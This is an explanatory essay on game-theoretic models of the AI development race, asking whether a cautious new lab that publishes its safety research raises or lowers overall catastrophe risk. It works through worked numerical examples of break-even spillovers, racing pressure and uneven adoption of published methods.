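# Safety research spillovers from a cautious lab in models of the AI race

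## The question and the parts of a model that can answer it

A few companies are competing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Many of the people who run or study these companies think AGI could cause a catastrophe if its makers are careless. Economists and AI researchers analyse this competition with race models, which are mathematical games in which several labs trade safety against speed and the first to finish takes most of the prize. They mostly study how the danger changes with the number of labs, the size of the prize or the rules. A narrower question concerns a lab that joins the race because its founders worry about the danger, and that publishes its safety research where its rivals can use it.

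Suppose two AI labs are racing, and some researchers who think both are careless start a third. The new lab trains large AI models, sells access to them, and publishes its research on alignment (making an AI system do what its makers intend) and interpretability (working out what happens inside a system, such as what its internal signals stand for and how they produce an answer). The two older labs, the incumbents, can read the papers for free and may build the methods into their own systems, a benefit called the spillover. But the new lab, the cautious entrant, is also one more competitor for the incumbents to beat. Whether its entry makes a disaster more or less likely depends on the size of the spillover relative to the effect of the added competition, and anyone using a model of the race has to put a size on each.

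### Why each lab cuts safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) sets out a simple race model that later authors still use. Each lab has a fixed level of skill at building AI and picks a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (full precautions). Its score is its skill minus s, and the lab with the highest score wins. The winner's system works safely with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s, so the risk depends only on the winner's safety level. A lab gets 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival wins safely. Here e is enmity, meaning how much the lab minds a rival's safe victory, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (as much as a disaster).

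To predict what the labs will do, Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no lab gains by changing only its own. If a lab lowers its safety level slightly, its score rises and it becomes more likely to finish first. At safety level s, the lab's own win is worth s to it on average, and a win by an equally careful rival is worth s(1 − e), so finishing first instead of that rival is worth s times e. But lowering safety also raises the chance of disaster in the races the lab would have won anyway. The lab and its rivals keep lowering their safety levels as long as the gain is larger than the loss, and stop when the two balance. Armstrong and colleagues describe this as a ratchet and warn that the equilibrium may be very dangerous.

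An equilibrium need not please anyone. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) gives the average payoff of each lab in the same model, once differences in skill even out and each of the n labs is equally likely to win. A lab collects 1/n of the expected safety level from its own victories, and (n − 1)/n of it, scaled down by 1 − e, from the victories of others. The two parts add up to

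expected safety × (1 − e(n − 1)/n).

Every lab does better when the race as a whole is safer. With two labs and an enmity of 0.5, each lab's payoff is three quarters of the safety level, which is 0.375 if both choose 0.5 and 0.675 if both choose 0.9. Both would prefer 0.9. But a lab that moves to 0.9 alone loses the race to the other, and if both moved, each would be tempted to cut safety again. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes the result as a collective action problem, in which all companies invest less in safety than they would like and end up in about the same relative positions as before.

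A small game shows how much the outcome depends on the size of the risk. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), two firms each develop either safely or unsafely throughout. A safe firm earns 59 against another safe firm and 5.4 against an unsafe one. An unsafe firm earns 121.6 against a safe rival and 68 against another unsafe one, in both cases multiplied by its chance of escaping disaster. If that chance is 60%, the payoffs to a firm are as follows.

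| | Rival is safe | Rival is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Firm is safe | 59 | 5.4 |
| Firm is unsafe | 73.0 | 40.8 |

Each firm earns more by being unsafe, whatever its rival does, so both end up with 40.8 when they could have had 59. Being unsafe remains the better choice for each firm as long as the risk of disaster is below about 51.5%. Between 51.5% and 92.1%, both-safe and both-unsafe are each an equilibrium, and the outcome depends on what each firm expects of the other. Above 92.1%, the only equilibrium is for both to be safe. With the same payoffs, two unsafe firms earn more than two safe ones when the risk is under about 13%, so the claim that all the labs would prefer a slower race is true only if they see the danger as large enough.

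The gap can be very wide in more realistic models. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three labs from the point where AI automates machine learning engineering to the point where it surpasses human scientists in every field. This takes 18 months when the labs race, and would take 69 months under a single rule chosen to maximise their joint payoff. The inputs are illustrative and come largely from a scenario rather than measurements, and the joint payoff excludes everyone who does not own a lab.

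The models differ on who is harmed when a careless lab causes a disaster. In the two-firm game above, a safe firm keeps its 5.4 even if its unsafe rival has a disaster. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, a disaster leaves every lab with nothing, and in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) research also creates a hazard common to all. A lab that publishes its safety research gains from making a rival safer only if the rival's disaster would harm it too. When the disaster is shared, each rise in the safety of a rival that wins is worth 1 − e times as much to the lab as the same rise in its own safety. A founder with little enmity (a low e) then has a selfish reason to publish, on top of any altruistic one.

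### When safety research is a public good

Economists call something a public good when one person's use of it leaves no less for others and nobody can keep others from using it. A lighthouse is the textbook example. A published alignment method comes close, because ten labs can train their systems with it as easily as one can, and the lab that published it cannot stop competitors from using it.

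Safety research fits that description only if the lab publishes it and rivals can use it, and much of it fails one of these conditions. A method kept in-house helps no one else, however useful it would be to them. Even when research is published, a tool for inspecting one company's model may not work on a model with another design, and a paper without code or with large computing demands may help only the few labs that could have done the work themselves. When research fixes the quirks of a single product, the company that pays for it gets nearly all the benefit. More general work on how to keep very capable systems under control has the widest use, but companies can charge the least for it, which is one reason *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) predicts that the market will supply too little of it.

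As Gan stresses, publishing safety findings also has different effects from publishing capability findings, which make systems more powerful. In Gan's model, if every lab published its capability findings at once, no lab could get ahead and all of them would slow to the jointly best pace. Actual releases fall short of this because they come late, leave some research out, and reach foreign competitors as well. Sharing an interpretability method, by contrast, gives no lab a reason to stop racing, because each still has its own lead to protect. It changes how dangerous the race is, and possibly how fast the labs choose to go.

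A cautious entrant can publish safety research without any agreement among the labs, and the incumbents need only read it. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) proposes that leading labs work together on safety to escape a race to the bottom, but that would require all of them to take part.

### What changes when the entrant joins

The first change is racing pressure, the fall in safety that comes from having one more competitor close behind or ahead. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, an extra lab lowers everyone's chance of winning, so each lab has less to lose by being careless. In two of the three versions of their model, more labs always mean more danger. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) also finds that more firms make the race riskier, but for a different reason. Its firms divide scarce resources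 between speed and safety, and splitting the industry among more firms moves resources towards speed.

The entrant also adds to shared safety knowledge, which can have two effects. It can reduce how much speed a lab gives up for each unit of safety. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) notes that safer designs can perform worse, and recommends research to improve their performance until the sacrifice is small. In the basic race model, each unit of safety always takes one unit off a lab's score. Alternatively, a published method may remove part of the remaining danger without slowing anybody down, whatever else a lab does.

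Finally, the likely winner changes. The survival probability, the chance that the winner causes no disaster, is the average of the labs' safety levels, each weighted by that lab's chance of winning. A careful lab raises the average only in proportion to its chance of winning, and its care lowers that chance. Under the scoring rule above, a lab with a safety level of 0.9 beats one at 0.5 only if its skill is more than 0.4 higher.

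Some invented numbers show how these changes combine. Suppose both incumbents run at a safety level of 0.6, so the survival probability is 0.6. The entrant arrives with a safety level of 0.9, the added pressure pushes the incumbents down to 0.5, and the entrant wins one race in ten. The survival probability becomes 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.54. To bring it back to 0.6, the entrant's published methods would have to remove about 13% of the danger in the incumbents' systems, and the incumbents would have to avoid using the improvement to go faster. That 13% is the break-even spillover, the smallest one that makes the race as safe as it was before entry. If the same entrant won one race in three, the survival probability would be 0.63, so entry would make the race safer even if the entrant published nothing.

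Optimists think that the race would go on without the cautious lab, and that its research produces safety methods its rivals would not have developed in time. They add that the lab might finish first, and that its example may lead rivals to match its precautions, which supporters call a "race to the top". Sceptics reply that the extra competition is certain, while the research helps only if rivals adopt it and do not treat the added safety as permission to speed up. They also point out that some alignment methods make a product more useful to customers, so publishing them may make rivals' models more capable as well as safer.

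### Which models supply which part

The effect of an additional lab is the part the literature covers best, in work by Armstrong and colleagues, Gan, and Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues. They do not all treat entry the same way. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues split a fixed pool of industry resources among more firms. In Gan's model, every new lab brings its own computing power, which is closer to a start-up raising new money.

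The nearest published work on an entrant that differs from the incumbents is again by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, who find that "cautious public entry", by a government project that puts safety before speed, can improve welfare in some environments. UChicago Harris says such a project would help by offering a safer route to the technology and by encouraging private firms to behave more cautiously. Its description does not mention research that those firms could reuse.

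Other models also include safety knowledge. In Gan's model, safety research builds up a stock of knowledge that lowers the danger at every later stage of development, but each lab keeps its findings to itself except under full openness. In *AI Safety and Competition*, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) let one firm learn from another. Two firms with similar technology decide when to release it, and an early release reveals whether that technology is safe. The rival can wait and learn from the release without taking the risk itself, so competition sometimes leads firms to rush and sometimes to wait too long. In their model, though, the knowledge comes from a risky public release, whereas a lab that publishes its research can share knowledge without that risk. *Who's Driving?* (2025) treats shared safety investments as more valuable when more developers take part, and uses this to design terms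 on which developers would cooperate.

None of these models contains both a cautious entrant and published safety research that incumbents can use, and no joint model appears to have come out by October 2026. Anyone who wants the answer has to combine the models and is responsible for the result. The combination is also rough, because a safety level in the model of Armstrong and colleagues is a probability for a race that happens once, while Gan measures danger per month, so a number from one cannot be used directly in the other. Worked examples that combine them illustrate how the effects interact but do not estimate the actual danger.

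The first step is to measure how much an extra lab adds to racing pressure when no lab shares its research. The second step assumes that incumbents can use the entrant's research to make safety easier to achieve, and finds the break-even spillover. The third accounts for risk compensation, in which labs give up part of a safety gain to go faster. The fourth accounts for timing, because a method helps only if it is ready before the first lab finishes. The analysis then considers two responses outside the basic game. Incumbents may do less safety research of their own once another lab supplies it, which economists call crowding out, or they may raise their standards to match the entrant's. The last step is to compare the results with the record of Anthropic, the company that most resembles the entrant in the example.

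## Step one: measure the pressure an extra lab adds

The spillover has to make up for the safety lost when a new competitor joins a race without shared research. The model Armstrong and colleagues published in *AI & Society* in 2016 is simple enough to work through by hand.

### A race in which every lab knows its rivals' skill

Each lab's skill is a random number between 0 and μ, with every value equally likely. A larger μ makes skill matter more compared with corner-cutting. If μ is 1, going from full precautions to none raises a lab's score by as much as the gap in skill between the best possible lab and the worst. If μ is 10, it raises the score by a tenth of that gap. A lab's score is its skill minus s, but adding 1 to every score doesn't change who wins, so the score can also be treated as skill plus (1 − s), where 1 − s is the risk the lab takes.

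Now suppose that all the labs can see each other's skill, and that the leader is ahead of the runner-up by a capability gap Δ. If the leader runs at safety level s, the runner-up can overtake only by going below s − Δ. A win at that level is worth almost s − Δ to the runner-up. Staying behind is worth (1 − e)s, because the leader avoids disaster with probability s and the runner-up values a rival's safe win at 1 − e. So the runner-up attacks if

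s − Δ > (1 − e)s, which simplifies to s > Δ/e.

The leader can hold a safety level of at most Δ/e without provoking an attack. It settles at s = Δ/e, or at s = 1 if the gap Δ is at least e.

With a gap of 0.1 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.2. To overtake, the runner-up would have to drop just below 0.1, where winning is worth just under 0.1 to it. Staying behind is worth half of 0.2, or 0.1, so it has no reason to overtake. If the leader chose 0.3 instead, the runner-up could win at almost 0.2, which beats the 0.15 it would get by staying behind.

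Armstrong and colleagues give this formula, but it describes only one of several equilibria. Any safety level for the leader between Δ and Δ/e is an equilibrium if the runner-up's level is exactly Δ lower and the leader wins ties. The leader would lose the race by being more careful and gain nothing by being less careful, and the runner-up would not gain enough from lowering its own safety to win. In the example, the leader's level can be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.2, and Armstrong and colleagues use the safest equilibrium.

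There is a good argument for their choice of the safest equilibrium. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2024) studies a race in which a small lead makes victory more likely but doesn't guarantee it. An early draft of that article, *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Emery, Park and Trager, 2022), proves that with two labs and some luck in the result, there is only one equilibrium. As the luck shrinks towards zero, the leader's safety level approaches Δ/e and the runner-up's approaches (1 − e)Δ/e. The less safe equilibria exist only when the better score is certain to win, which is never true in a real race. When e is 1, the choice makes no difference, because Δ and Δ/e are equal and the leader's safety level equals its lead.

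### How much one more lab adds

The average risk depends on how large the gap at the top usually is. If n labs land at random on a line of length μ, they cut it into n + 1 pieces, and each piece has the same average length, μ/(n + 1). The gap between the top two labs is one of those pieces. Dividing by e gives the average safety level of the winner, so as long as μ is no larger than e,

survival probability = μ / (e(n + 1)).

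With e and μ both at 1, the survival probability is 1/(n + 1), so the risk of disaster is 67% with two labs, 75% with three and 80% with four. Adding a third lab lowers the survival probability by 8.3 percentage points, a fourth by 5 and a fifth by 3.3. A lab that joins n others lowers it by 1/((n + 1)(n + 2)), so a cautious entrant adds the most risk when few labs are already racing.

These are very high risks, and they come from extreme inputs, with enmity at its maximum. When μ is larger than e, some leaders are far enough ahead to be completely safe, and Armstrong and colleagues have a longer formula for the average. The result depends only on the ratio of μ to e, so halving the enmity has the same effect as doubling the importance of skill. With μ at 1 the formula gives these risks:

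| Enmity (e) | Two labs | Three labs | Four labs | Added by the third lab |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67% | 75% | 80% | 8.3 points |
| 0.5 | 42% | 53% | 61% | 11.5 points |
| 0.25 | 23% | 32% | 39% | 8.7 points |
| 0.1 | 10% | 14% | 18% | 4.4 points |

A third lab does the most harm when enmity between labs is moderate. When enmity is high, safety is already so low that another lab can't reduce it much, and when enmity is low, most leading labs are safe whether or not a third joins. A less hostile industry is much safer overall, but the entrant's spillover may have to offset just as much added risk there.

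Armstrong and colleagues conclude that the most useful way to change the number of teams is to encourage them to merge. Researchers who leave a lab to found a more careful one increase that number.

### What the entrant's own caution changes

So far the new lab has behaved like all the others. A natural way to make it cautious is to give it a lower e, so that it cares about avoiding disaster and does not much mind which lab gets there first. Armstrong and colleagues give every lab the same e, but the model is easy to extend because the attack condition applies to each lab separately.

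The runner-up's enmity, e, limits how safe the leader can be. If the runner-up is 0.1 behind and has an e of 1, the leader has to drop to a safety level of 0.1. If the runner-up's e is 0.25, the leader can run at 0.4. A cautious lab in second place therefore puts much less pressure on the leader than a reckless one with the same skill.

A cautious lab in first place gets no such benefit. The formula doesn't include its own e, so if its closest rival has an e of 1 and is 0.1 behind, it has to run at a safety level of 0.1, just as a reckless leader would. If it stood aside, a less skilled rival would win with even fewer precautions. Given what the rival does, the cautious lab can always beat it at a safety level Δ higher, so winning looks like the responsible choice. This is close to how the founders of a cautious lab would justify competing at the frontier, and in the model the reasoning is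 correct. However, an outsider watching such a lab in the lead would see almost no precautions.

These two facts are enough to work out the average harm from a cautious entrant. Suppose two incumbents, each with e = 1, are racing, and μ = 1. An entrant then joins whose skill is drawn from the same distribution as theirs, so it is equally likely to rank first, second or third.

If it ranks first, the incumbent behind it limits its safety to the gap between them, which averages 1/4. If it ranks third, the two incumbents set the pace between themselves and the average is again 1/4. Its caution matters only if it ranks second. Then the leader can run at the gap to the entrant divided by e, or at the full distance to the other incumbent if that is smaller, and this averages 1/2 − e/4. Taking the three cases together, with e now standing for the entrant's enmity,

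survival probability = 1/3 − e/12.

Before the entry it was 1/3. An ordinary competitor with an e of 1 lowers it to 25%, as before. An entrant with an e of 0.25 lowers it to about 31%, and one with an e of 0 leaves it unchanged. The drop is proportional to the entrant's own enmity, so a very cautious lab causes almost none. In this setting, caution alone can't raise it above 1/3. Any net gain has to come from published research, or from an advantage the calculation leaves out, such as a better than average chance of winning.

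A real entrant would plausibly add some pressure. Enmity (e) measures how much a lab minds a rival winning *safely*. A founder who fears only accidents has a low e, but one who also thinks rivals would misuse a perfectly obedient AGI has a high e, and people often hold both worries. The incumbents also need to know that the entrant is cautious. A leader that mistakes it for an ordinary competitor will cut its own safety to Δ, whatever the entrant would actually have done.

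Some experimental evidence also suggests that temperament matters less than position. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, people played a repeated race game in which they could develop safely or unsafely. Those who were ahead tended to make fewer unsafe choices, and falling behind sustained the incentive to make them. Players' measured attitudes to risk explained their choices less well than their position and what had happened in earlier rounds. A short game is a weak guide to how companies behave with billions of dollars at stake, but the result fits a model in which a cautious lab under pressure acts much like its rivals.

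### When labs split a fixed pool of resources

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, each lab's skill is given and the lab chooses only its level of safety. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also let each lab choose its speed, by dividing its share of the industry's fixed pool of resources between speed and safety.

An example with invented numbers shows why this makes entry harmful. Two firms have 50 units of money each and spend 60% of it on speed, which leaves each with 20 units for safety. When a third firm enters, the same 100 units are split three ways, and the stiffer competition makes each firm spend 70% of its share on speed. The industry's total spending on speed rises from 60 to 70 units, and each firm's safety budget falls from 20 to 10. In the model, conditional doom risk, the chance of catastrophe given that somebody reaches AGI, rises with total spending on speed.

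The economists also identify a critical market size above which the expected value of achieving AGI turns from positive to negative for a firm. Firms race even above that size. Wioletta Dziuda, one of them, explains in a UChicago Harris summary (2026) that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so firms "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins".

A cautious founder who says the race will happen with or without the new lab is making the same argument. It can be right for each firm that makes it and still leave everyone worse off, because every firm that enters gives the others one more competitor. The argument justifies a new lab only if the lab also changes something else about the race.

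In this model, more resources per firm always bring AGI sooner, but their effect on conditional doom risk depends on whether the number of firms exceeds the critical size. According to UChicago Harris, extra resources may make development safer when there are few firms, because developers can then afford safety alongside capability. Above the critical size, extra resources make development more dangerous. An entrant that pushes the industry past that size could therefore cause every later round of funding to increase the risk, including the incumbents' own.

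However, the economists find that a firm can sometimes gain by committing to spend more on safety and move more slowly. If the commitment is convincing, its competitors should slow down too, and everybody can end up better off. This only works if the firm cannot change its mind later. In the calculation with Δ/e, the cautious leader had made no such commitment, which is why its caution did not raise its own safety level.

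In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, a commitment to safety can be powerful, but it fails easily. Suppose a cautious lab has a skill of 0.9, and its only rival has a skill of 0.8 and an e of 1. Without a commitment, the cautious lab wins at a safety level of 0.1. If it binds itself to a level of 0.9, its score falls to 0, and the rival can win at a safety level of almost 0.8. The cautious lab loses the race, but the chance of survival rises from 10% to nearly 80%. If the cautious lab's own e is 0.25, it prefers this outcome, which is worth 0.6 to it, compared with 0.1 for winning.

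If there is a second rival with a skill of 0.75 and the same e of 1, the two rivals still race each other when the cautious lab steps back, and the better one chooses a safety level of only 0.05. The cautious lab's commitment halves the chance of survival. Restraint by one lab helps when its rivals were racing mainly against it, but can backfire when they are also racing each other. Gan reaches a milder conclusion with a different model: if one lab slows to the jointly best pace, the others slow only part of the way, and their response depends on how the race divides the prize.

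A pause is also easier to sustain for a firm that is ahead. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* models two firms that choose how fast to advance while safety knowledge grows at a fixed rate. In one pattern of play, the firm that is behind always races. The leader advances a chosen distance past what is safe, then waits until either safety knowledge or its rival catches up. A new lab close behind the leader would shorten that wait.

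Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that a cautious public project entering the race can help, but this may not hold for a private lab. A government can fund a slow project for years without customers, so its promise to put safety first is easier to believe. A company that has to raise money and compete with its rivals for sales has more trouble making the same promise credible.

### When any lab's system can cause the disaster

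In both models so far, only the winner can cause a catastrophe. Mattias Polborn, who later co-developed the fixed-pool model, studied a race in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (2025) in which every lab ends up with a product and any of them could cause a catastrophe. He reaches nearly the opposite conclusion about the number of labs: two is the worst case, and adding more makes the equilibrium safer or leaves it unchanged.

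In his model each lab chooses how much to restrict its technology, and fewer restrictions make the product stronger. If the least restricted product crosses a danger threshold, which nobody knows in advance, everyone is destroyed. A lab that is stricter than its rivals therefore loses market share without reducing anyone's risk. So all the labs end up with the same restrictions, and the lab that most wants to win determines how strict they can be.

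Adding labs has two opposing effects on the temptation to loosen restrictions. It weakens the temptation because a slight loosening is less likely to win the contest against many rivals than against one. It also strengthens it a little, because each lab expects a smaller share of the prize and so has less to lose. The loss from being destroyed is the same however many labs there are, so the first effect is larger as long as no lab values winning more than survival. In Polborn's example, the prize is worth a tenth of what a lab would lose in a disaster, and small advantages are very decisive. His formula gives a risk of 42% with two labs, 39% with three and 35% with four. These figures are for the safest equilibrium. There is always another equilibrium in which every lab drops all restrictions.

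In this model, a cautious lab that enters the race loosens its restrictions to match the other labs, so its caution has no effect. Its arrival still lowers the risk by reducing the reward for recklessness.

The result depends on all the labs sharing the same safety threshold. If a given level of restrictions is safe for one lab, it is safe for all, so a third lab at that level adds no danger. Suppose instead that each lab's system has an independent 10% chance of going wrong. Then the chance that at least one goes wrong is 19% with two labs and 27% with three, even if nobody changes their behaviour. Gan considers a similar case, in which each lab adds its own fixed hazard. The labs may slow down as more of them join, but total risk still rises in the cases he calibrates. Whether an alignment failure would come from a flaw shared by all current methods or from one company's mistakes is an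 open technical question, and the answer may determine whether a new lab raises or lowers total risk.

Emery and colleagues consider a middle case with two labs, where overall safety is a weighted average of the winner's precautions and the loser's. In their simulations, the race becomes more dangerous as the loser's weight rises from zero to half. Losers tend to be weaker labs that cut more corners, and each lab is tempted to rely on the other's precautions. Under this weighting, even an entrant that is likely to lose affects overall safety through its own precautions.

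### New resources or diverted ones

The pressure the entrant adds also depends on where its people and money come from. The fixed-pool model assumes they all come from the industry's existing stock, while the random-skills calculation assumes the incumbents stay as strong as they were. A real start-up does some of both, since it may raise new money from investors but hire many of its researchers from competing labs.

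The difference can change the sign of the result. Suppose two incumbents have skills of 0.8 and 0.6, and e is 1 for every lab. The leader's safety level then equals its lead over the next lab, which is 0.2. If an entrant with new resources has a skill of 0.7, the lead and the safety level both fall to 0.1.

If the entrant instead takes staff from the leader, the leader might fall to 0.7 while the entrant starts at 0.5. The safety level is again 0.1, but now because the leader is weaker, and the entrant's own position makes no difference. If the entrant takes staff from the runner-up, which falls to 0.5, the leader is 0.3 ahead of everyone and can run at a safety level of 0.3. Entry then makes the race safer before the new lab publishes anything. Entry has no such benefit in the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, because each firm gets a smaller share and so has less to spend on safety.

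When people leave an incumbent to found a new lab, whether the race gets worse depends partly on how far ahead the incumbent was and whether it can replace them. If investors make up the incumbent's losses within a year, the new lab has added to the total resources in the race rather than just diverting some from the incumbent.

### What the labs know about each other

Armstrong and colleagues also solve their model for labs that know only their own skill and for labs that know nobody's skill, including their own. They argue that the second case is more realistic than it sounds, because companies know their own resources but not how hard the remaining problems are. A lab that knows nobody's skill sets its safety level at μ/(en), and a lab that knows only its own skill x sets it at x/(en − e + 1), with a maximum of 1 in both cases. With μ at 1, the risk of disaster is as follows.

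| What each lab knows | e = 1, two labs | e = 1, three labs | e = 0.5, two labs | e = 0.5, three labs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's skill | 50% | 67% | 0% | 33% |
| Only its own skill | 67% | 75% | 56% | 63% |
| Everyone's skill | 67% | 75% | 42% | 53% |

At an enmity of 0.5, a third lab adds 33, 7 or 11 points of risk, depending only on what information the labs have. Risk in this model is always lowest when they have none, but that is also when an entrant can increase it most.

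Labs respond to an entrant's skill if they can see it, and otherwise to the number of competitors. Suppose the leader has a skill of 0.9, the runner-up 0.7 and a weak entrant 0.3, with e equal to 1. If skills are public, the leader's safety level stays at 0.2 when the entrant arrives. If each lab knows only its own skill, the leader's safety level drops from 0.45 to 0.30, because the leader can't rule out that the newcomer is right behind it. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a model of competing states, has a similar result: a weak laggard does not use a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader.

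The one exception to the rule that more labs mean more danger also occurs under private knowledge. If skill matters much more than corner-cutting, only low-skill labs take risks, and adding labs makes a low-skill winner less likely. With μ at 4 and e at 0.5, the risk falls from 4.7% with two labs to 3.1% with three. The risk is already small under these conditions, so an extra lab can't reduce it by much.

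Armstrong and colleagues warn that learning about rivals can raise the risk, but Emery-Xu and colleagues find that this depends on the kind of race. When labs learn each other's abilities, they may discover that they are far apart and compete less, or that they are close and compete harder. In the draft's simulations with an enmity of 0.9, public knowledge was more dangerous than private knowledge only in highly decisive races, where a small lead nearly always wins, and was safer in races with more luck. Small leads may be decisive when progress comes mostly from using more computing power on known methods, and are less so when it depends on finding an unknown idea. An entrant that publishes research shows its rivals something of how capable it is, so openness about safety can also affect this risk.

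Labs may be just as uncertain about each other's intentions. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that each raise the risk of a shared disaster for as long as they keep developing. When the risk is high enough relative to the profits, each firm prefers to stop if the other does. If each can see immediately that the other has stopped, both stop by a definite point. If they find out too slowly, there are equilibria in which neither ever stops and disaster is certain. The same happens when each firm puts too high a probability on its rival being a type that never stops.

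But when trust is moderate, better monitoring can make a firm wait for proof that its rival has stopped before stopping itself, which can eliminate an equilibrium in which both would have stopped at once. The lesson for a cautious entrant is that its restraint will slow the incumbents only if they can see it and believe it will last.

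## Step two: let rivals use the research to make safety cheaper

The entrant's research could make up for the competitive pressure it adds by reducing how much safety slows a lab down. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, a lab gives up one unit of its score for every unit of safety. Suppose the entrant publishes a training method that protects just as well but slows development less, so that a lab using it gives up only c units of score per unit of safety, with c below 1. *To regulate or not* (2019) includes a similar tradeoff, in which developers who follow safety procedures pay a cost that careless ones avoid and also progress more slowly. The formulas below use the version of Armstrong and colleagues' model in which every lab knows its rivals' skill, and add the assumption that one lab's published research lowers c for the others. They are an illustration, not a published result.

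### What a lower price does

A lab's score is now skill + 1 − c·s. The leader is ahead by Δ and runs at safety level s. To overtake, the runner-up has to make up the gap by cutting safety, and since each unit of safety it drops frees only c units of score, it has to go below s − Δ/c. A win there is worth almost s − Δ/c to it, and staying behind is worth (1 − e)s as before. So it attacks if

s − Δ/c > (1 − e)s, which simplifies to s > Δ/(c·e).

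The leader therefore chooses a safety level of s = Δ/(c·e), or full safety if Δ is at least c·e. With a gap Δ of 0.1 and an enmity e of 0.5, its safety level is 0.2 when c is 1 and about 0.27 when c is 0.75.

When precautions slow labs down less, safety always rises in this model, because cutting corners gains a lab less speed. Before the discovery, the runner-up could close a gap of 0.1 by giving up 0.1 of safety. Now it has to give up 0.133, which makes overtaking less attractive and lets the leader be more careful.

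The leader gives up c·s of its score for safety, where c is the score lost per unit of safety, and this amount equals Δ/e whatever the value of c. When a new method lowers c, the leader therefore becomes safer but no faster, until it reaches full safety. This result depends on the method lowering c. If a method instead removes some of the danger without slowing the lab, whatever the lab does, the lab still gains as much by cutting corners. Step three covers that case.

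Since c and e appear only as a product, cutting the price of safety by a quarter has the same effect as cutting every lab's enmity by a quarter. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* has a formula of the same shape for a policy in which every lab promises to donate part of its profits if it wins. If the labs value the donations as highly as their own profits, a 25% pledge lowers enmity by a quarter. If they value the donations halfway between their own profits and a disaster, the pledge must be 40%. Research can make safety cheaper without such an agreement, but only if someone makes the discovery.

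### How large the discovery has to be

Replacing e with c·e in the formula of Armstrong and colleagues gives the average risk after publication. With e and μ both at 1, and k standing for the cut in price (k = 1 − c), the survival probability with three labs is

(1 + k + k² + k³) / 4.

With two labs and no spillover it was 1/3. The race is as safe as before the entry if the two are equal, which means

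k + k² + k³ = 1/3.

The solution is k ≈ 0.253, so the entrant's research has to make safety about 25% cheaper for every lab to cancel the effect of the entrant's arrival. With n incumbents, the same steps give k close to 1/(n + 2), so the required cut shrinks as the number of labs grows.

| Incumbents before entry | Cut needed, e = 1 | Cut needed, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Two | 25.3% | 29.2% |
| Three | 20.0% | 21.8% |
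| Four | 16.7% | 17.5% |

The cut can come from several papers combined. Three methods that each take 10% off the price leave it at 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 0.73, which is low enough for a third lab to break even when e is 1.

Enmity affects the break-even cut less than it affects the risk itself. As enmity (e) falls from 1 to 0.1, the required cut rises only from 25% to 33%. When enmity is low, the race is already fairly safe, so the same percentage cut removes fewer points of risk. What the labs know about each other matters more. If each lab knows only its own skill, the required cut is 25% at an enmity of 1 and only 16% at 0.5. If no lab knows any lab's skill, including its own, the required cut is 33% in both cases.

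All these figures are for an entrant that publishes its research but is otherwise an ordinary competitor. In step one, an entrant with low enmity put less pressure on the leader, so it can break even with a much smaller cut in the cost of safety. With incumbents at an enmity of 1 and μ at 1, the survival probability after entry is close to (1/3 − e/12)/c, where e is the entrant's own enmity. Breaking even means keeping this at 1/3, which requires a cut of about e/4. A cautious entrant with an e of 0.25 has to make safety only about 6% cheaper. If the incumbents mistake it for an ordinary rival, the requirement goes back up to 25%, so a cautious lab has a practical reason to make its intentions easy to check.

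### Who takes up the method

So far every lab has used the method. In practice some labs may ignore it, and the result then depends on which ones do. Let the leader's price be c1 and the runner-up's c2. If the leader runs at s, the runner-up can overtake at a safety level just below (c1·s − Δ)/c2. Comparing this with the value of staying behind gives

s = Δ / (c1 − c2(1 − e)),

with a maximum of 1. Take a gap of 0.3, an enmity of 0.5 and a method that cuts the price by a quarter.

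| Who uses the method | Leader's price | Runner-up's price | Leader's safety level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 1 | 1 | 0.60 |
| Both | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| Only the leader | 0.75 | 1 | 1.00 |
| Only the runner-up | 1 | 0.75 | 0.48 |

If only the runner-up adopts the method, the race becomes less safe than it was before anyone published. A leader with a safety level of 0.6 gives up 0.6 of its score, and the runner-up starts 0.3 behind, so the runner-up can overtake while giving up almost 0.3 of its own score. Without the method, that allows a safety level of 0.3, which is exactly what staying behind is worth to the runner-up. With the method, it allows 0.4, so the runner-up tries to overtake. To prevent this, the leader has to lower its safety level to 0.48, where the runner-up could win only with a safety level of 0.24 and would gain nothing by trying. The runner-up's own safety level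 also falls, from 0.3 to 0.24, even though it has the better method.

A very large discovery could reverse this. If it cut the runner-up's price of safety by 80% or more, the model would have another equilibrium, in which the runner-up wins at full safety and the leader prefers to let it win.

If the runner-up gets the full benefit of the research and the leader gets only a share of it, the race becomes safer only when that share is larger than 1 − e, where e is the level of enmity. The leader has to get more than half of the runner-up's improvement at an enmity of 0.5, and more than nine tenths at 0.1. Uneven adoption is therefore most dangerous among labs that don't much mind each other winning. In such a race, the runner-up holds back mainly because the leader's victory would be safer than its own, and a better method narrows that difference. At an enmity of 1, the runner-up never holds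 back for that reason, so only the amount the leader must give up for safety matters.

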